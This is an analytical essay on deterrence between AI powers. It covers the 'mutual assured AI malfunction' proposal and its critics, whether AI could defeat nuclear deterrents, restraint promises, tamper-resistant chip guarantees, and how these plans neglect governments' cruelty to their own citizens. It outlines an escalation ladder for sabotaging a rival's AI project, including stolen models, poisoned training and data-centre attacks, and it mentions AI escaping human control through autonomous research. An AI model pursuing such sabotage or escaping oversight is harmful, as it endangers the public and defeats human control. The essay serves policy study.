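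Countries can protect themselves to some extent by running models that anyone may download, the best of which are Chinese, but they lose some capability by doing so. In July 2026 British and American government testers set models to break into a simulated company network. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded six or seven times. China could also stop releasing new models, but neither Beijing nor Washington can easily withdraw a copy that a government has already downloaded. A country with a copy and enough chips to run it could therefore criticise either of them without losing all its AI at once.

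## Deterrence between AI powers and what it protects

The largest powers fear conquest by a rival using AI more than they fear losing a supplier's chips or models. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AI approaches human ability in all areas. Strategists have proposed threats, promises and tamper-resistant chips to keep that race from ending in war or in one country's domination of the rest. If their proposals work, several powers will survive and none will become a hegemon, but the people those powers rule may be no safer.

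### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

The best-known proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power will let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, without trying to stop it. The rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and invent weapons that nobody else could match. Other governments would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished, and each side, knowing this, would hesitate to start. The three writers call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already describes relations between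 the United States and China.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe attacks on a rival's AI project that escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developers' messages. Hackers or blackmailed insiders might then steal the model or secretly sabotage its training, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Next would come open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missile strikes, then threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to explain these steps to each other in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a general war. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified, because a project that nobody could attack would frighten other states.

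Critics doubt almost every part of this plan. An attacker must first know how far the rival has got, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder to find out than the plan's proponents admit. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not a better training method, which may be known only to a few researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without their plan, and that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. That is fair, but it suggests that the plan will work well only after rivals have agreed to inspections.

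The attacker must also know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a trigger for AI too: fully autonomous research, in which a huge number of AI systems design their successors without people. But AI was already writing most of the code for Anthropic's products by January 2026, so a company could approach full autonomy a few per cent at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks autonomous research could succeed within days or weeks, before anyone could respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months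 or years.

Even a government that knew when to strike might be unable to do it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he first made with two RAND colleagues, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects are fragile because they depend on a few enormous data centres, have lax security, and need supply chains that a powerful state could block for months. Building a data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. These answers are more convincing about delaying one large project than about disabling the AI that a country already runs in thousands of places, including its police stations.

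It is also unclear whether the threat would deter anyone. The RAND critics observe that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having rivals sabotage it. Suppose a government spends 5 on a project that would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, so the government goes ahead. A government considering a nuclear attack, by contrast, expects to lose its own cities. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat would still help by making the government spend heavily on protection and choose less dangerous methods, and that a government that ignored every warning could expect worse than sabotage.

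Mazarr worries most that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and start a war by misreading what it saw. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also finds that MAIM, in its current form, does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would offer anyone absolute power. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, keep up with each other's progress, and make their own systems hard to disable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

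MAIM probably works better as a prediction of what frightened governments would do than as a plan for keeping them calm. Mazarr's alternative looks safer, but outsiders have fewer ways to pressure a country whose AI they can't disable.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrents

Nuclear weapons may matter more than sabotage, because they could protect a lagging country even after its rival had built superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. A leader with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue other countries with drones or cyberweapons but would still fear their nuclear missiles. To gain a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer feared them, it would need to find its rivals' submarines and mobile launchers, shoot down their missiles, or stop their commanders from ordering a launch.

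Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. AI could pick out fainter traces from far more sensors than human analysts can follow, but it cannot find a submarine that has left no trace on any sensor. An attacker would also have to find nearly all of them. If it had a 95% chance of destroying each of four submarines at sea, there would still be about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) that at least one survived, and a single American submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each. This calculation assumes the four outcomes are independent, which may overstate the defender's chances, since a new kind of sensor that exposed one submarine might expose them all.

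Small failure rates are a problem for missile defence too. China had at least 600 warheads in 2025, by SIPRI's estimate. Suppose it could fire all of them, and two interceptors target each one with a 90% chance of hitting. On average, six warheads would get through, enough to destroy six cities. With four interceptors per warhead, the expected number falls to 0.06. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in which robot factories make thousands of interceptors for every missile. But extra interceptors help this much only if they fail independently, and a decoy that fools one will probably fool the rest. The threatened country could also build more missiles or deliver a bomb by ship, though it might eventually lose that contest if its economy were a hundredth the size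 of the leader's.

Governments have long planned for an attack on their command systems. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. North Korea's law on automatic launch serves the same purpose. Interfering with such arrangements might cause the launch the attacker wanted to prevent.

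Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that AI is unlikely to give any government enough confidence to attempt a disarming strike, though fear of one could still drive an arms race. Patell and Guest cite their work in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) and agree that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once before any government could have that confidence. This seems right for the next few years, but it is much less certain if one country has a decade's lead in every science.

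If the deterrents hold, the nuclear powers will survive, and their rulers will stay protected from the kind of foreign invasion that overthrew Pol Pot. If the deterrents fail, one state could become a hegemon. A leading state that was dominant in everything short of nuclear war could not safely invade Russia or China, but those countries could do very little about its prisons. A nuclear threat is believable when a country's own survival is at stake, but nobody would believe a Russian president who threatened to destroy Chicago, and lose Moscow, to free American prisoners.

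### Promising not to destroy other states

A country that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power may decide to attack first. Patell and Guest ask how the leading country, which they take to be the United States, could persuade others that it would leave them alone. They define "trampling" as exploiting a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival, and "restraint" as a strategy of not doing so.

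One approach is to attach a penalty to breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain V from trampling a rival and would lose m, in reputation or property, by breaking its word. In Patell and Guest's model, it keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. Losing m either way would not deter it, because it would end up with V − m if it trampled the rival and −m if it did not, and so would still prefer to trample whenever V was above zero. Sacrifices made as gestures of goodwill therefore prove little, because an aggressive leader would gladly make them to gain time.

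The leader's growing power makes m very hard to set. A trillion-dollar penalty is enormous today but might be trivial to a country whose output had grown a hundredfold, and foreign disapproval would matter less to a state that no longer needed foreigners. The leader's intentions may change too, since presidents leave office and great power can corrupt the people who hold it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other, but the promise lasted only as long as American leaders wanted it. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States thirty years later, though he had no plan to trample Russia.

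The other approach is for the leader to give up the ability to attack. It might build AI that lacks dangerous skills or refuses to use them against other countries. Its rivals would then have to inspect every system they knew about and make sure there were no others. They would also have to worry that an ordinary research model might invent a weapon or help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest discuss more speculative measures, including weapons that can fire only in response to an attack and equipment that locks or destroys itself if its owner strikes first. They concede that these need major technical work and are far outside normal policy.

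Weaker promises may be enough to prevent war if the rival is unsure whether the leader will trample it. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if trampled and 30 in a preventive war. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. Promises that lowered its estimate from 40% to 20% would prevent the war, although its government would still be afraid.

### Chips that enforce a balance

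Promises between states would be more believable if hardware enforced them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each powerful AI chip. The processor could let other states verify how the owner had used the chip, or block uses that an agreement forbade.

States could use such chips to preserve a balance of power. They might cap the computing power used to train a model, or require a leading state to share access to its best models. They might also let each bloc switch off much of the others' AI by withholding a licence. A leading state would prefer to offer a narrower "sovereignty guarantee", a promise that its AI will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or threaten them with powerful new weapons. That guarantee would let the leading state keep growing richer, so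 a lagging state has good reason to insist on a balance of power while it still has the strength to bargain.

Aarne and Petrie estimate that even a modest fear of disaster could be enough to keep governments in such an agreement. A simplified version of their calculation gives a similar result. In this version, a government values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. If it breaks the agreement first and has a 75% chance of winning, its expected payoff is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 when there is no risk of catastrophe. An 11% chance of catastrophe lowers this to about 1, no better than keeping the agreement. A fanatical government that valued victory at 3 would keep the agreement only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 56%.

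This calculation does not depend on how the governments treat their own people, so two dictatorships that routinely torture their citizens could keep the agreement as faithfully as two democracies.

The engineering is also far from ready. Rival countries would have to either design the processors together or check each other's parts, and they would have to watch the factories and track the chips. A government that secretly learned to defeat the protection could gain a large lead while everyone else obeyed the rules.

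### What the threats and promises leave out

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. But they justify sabotage by a rival's threat to other states' survival, either by winning a monopoly of power or by losing control of its AI. They want inspectors to distinguish projects that pose this threat from harmless consumer services. A system that tracks a minority's movements needs no superintelligence, so it would probably pass. Their proposed AI inspectors would examine a data centre's code and reveal little or nothing except whether it was building a forbidden model. That secrecy would make inspection acceptable to governments, but it would also hide the evidence human rights investigators need.

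Patell and Guest suggest protecting countries in the same way, by writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that tell AI systems how to behave. If that worked, American AI would refuse to help destroy China. It might also refuse to help stop a massacre in a small country, because doing so can require violating that country's sovereignty, as Vietnam did when it drove the Khmer Rouge out of power in Cambodia. Aschenbrenner goes further. According to Amadori and colleagues, once China and other adversaries saw that they could not win the race, he would offer them a deal that included "guaranteeing noninterference in their affairs". The winning country would then have promised not to question how they treat their prisoners, even though it had the power to demand almost anything.

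Peace between AI powers may require leaving each government free to treat its own people cruelly, and preventing nuclear war protects people in prison camps too. But these deterrence plans are meant to prevent war and conquest, and making governments safer from each other would not necessarily make them less cruel to their subjects.

MAIM could even make life harsher for some of a state's own people. It depends partly on spies and blackmailed insiders, so every government would have reason to suspect researchers with family or friends in a rival country. The United States had such fears in 1950, when it revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It restricted his movements for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the missile programme. A dictatorship that feared sabotage of its most important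 project might treat a whole minority far worse, as Pol Pot treated the people of his eastern provinces.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, suggests one measure that would help ordinary people directly. Each citizen would get a key to a share of computing power, which only that person could activate or lease to others. People without jobs would then still have something to withhold from their rulers, as workers can now withhold their labour. This would be an ingenious way to replace one of the internal checks that automation removes. However, Hendrycks and colleagues offer it as advice on domestic stability and do not ask foreign states to enforce it, and a government with obedient machines could cancel the keys.

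### Adding a condition on cruelty

The same tools might protect prisoners if a treaty let a power keep its access to shared AI, or its safety from sabotage, only as long as it did not torture or massacre the people it rules. Someone would have to verify compliance and act on violations.

Verification is probably the easier part. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee already has the right to visit any prison or police cell in the countries that have joined its convention. Governments can usually keep its reports secret, it cannot impose penalties, and Russia decided to leave the convention in 2025, but its work shows that states will sometimes let foreigners see their cells. Automation could help, because a sealed processor in every police robot might log each use of force in a record that officials could not alter. This would be better evidence than a human guard's word. But Aarne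 and Petrie warn that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping parcels or bombs. Engineers would have to design the whole robot around the record, and a ruler who wanted to hide something could use other robots or human torturers.

Enforcement is much harder. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a nearly automatic penalty, which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for the self-executing punishments they propose. If a party complained of serious violations, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. This mechanism did not apply when Iranian forces killed hundreds of protesters in November 2019, because the agreement covered only the nuclear programme. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025 over Iran's nuclear work. The negotiators had left out human rights because they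 believed, probably correctly, that they could not get a deal otherwise.

American presidents made a similar choice in the Cold War. Jimmy Carter cared more about Soviet dissidents than most, but he did not want to lose a nuclear treaty over their imprisonment. In February 1977 he said he could separate his support for human rights from arms talks with Moscow.

War would be an even less likely response, because even a small risk of nuclear retaliation could outweigh the lives saved, as with North Korea's prison camps. A government that believed its own country was about to disappear might accept a much larger risk. In the condition set out earlier, p could therefore be high for a bid to dominate the world and close to zero for torture, even though the same missiles and hackers were available in both cases.

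Cyberattacks would be less dangerous than missile strikes. A foreign power could disable surveillance cameras or corrupt lists of suspects, and a state that polices its people with software is more vulnerable to this than one that uses human informers. But hackers who know a way into a rival's systems usually save it for a war, because the rival will close it once they have used it. The ruler might also treat an attack on his police as an attempt to overthrow him.

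The hardware veto is the most promising place for a condition on cruelty, because a state that made everything it needed would still depend on foreigners if they could switch off its chips. L would be large again, and foreigners could impose it without a war. Storing chips abroad, which Patell and Guest suggest as security for a promise, could work similarly. The host country could seize the chips if their owner began a massacre, provided the owner was not strong enough to take them back.

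However, Aarne and Petrie recommend several protections against abuse that would also protect a cruel ruler. They want any agreement to deal only with genuine threats to international security. They suggest that a chip might keep running if any one of the major states licensed it, which would let a major state license its own police robots. They also suggest that models the authorities had once approved as safe might remain usable forever. These protections make sense because a general power to switch off other countries' machines would let strong governments punish any policy they disliked, including a humane one such as sheltering refugees.

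Every major power would also have to agree to the condition. China would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed its computers to be disabled over its conduct in Xinjiang. The United States would probably refuse too, since it has sanctioned the International Criminal Court for trying to judge officials of countries that never joined the court. A condition against mass killing might have a better chance than one against torture, since most governments have no plans to commit massacres and satellites can sometimes detect mass graves.

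### What several powers would keep possible

Defenders of deterrence can reply that it can be worth having even if it doesn't save prisoners directly, because it gives cruel governments time to change, and some do. After the Second World War Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union before it grew stronger. Such a war would have killed many of Stalin's victims along with his soldiers. Peace left them under his rule, but most of those who survived the camps went home in the 1950s, and Gorbachev released most of the remaining political prisoners in the late 1980s.

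A standoff between several powers also makes it possible for one of them to be a decent place to live. Both Gibbon's fugitive and Caplan's envious officials needed such a country. Under a hegemon, it would exist only as long as the hegemon allowed it. This is the best argument for preserving a balance of power, and it applies even if no power ever does anything to help another's prisoners.

Rulers in an automated world would have less to gain from imitating a freer neighbour. Fugitives would find it harder to get refuge if every power feared that they were saboteurs. Guarantees strong enough to make peace permanent might also entrench the governments. Patell and Guest warn that a technique for making AI respect sovereignty indefinitely could also lock in malicious principles.

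Hendrycks and colleagues do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope richer and calmer governments will eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision, and negotiate how to share the benefits. Those talks would be a good time to ask for prison visits and the right to emigrate, because each government would want something only the others could give. A humane government would have to ask before signing, because the agreement might commit it to leave the others' affairs alone.
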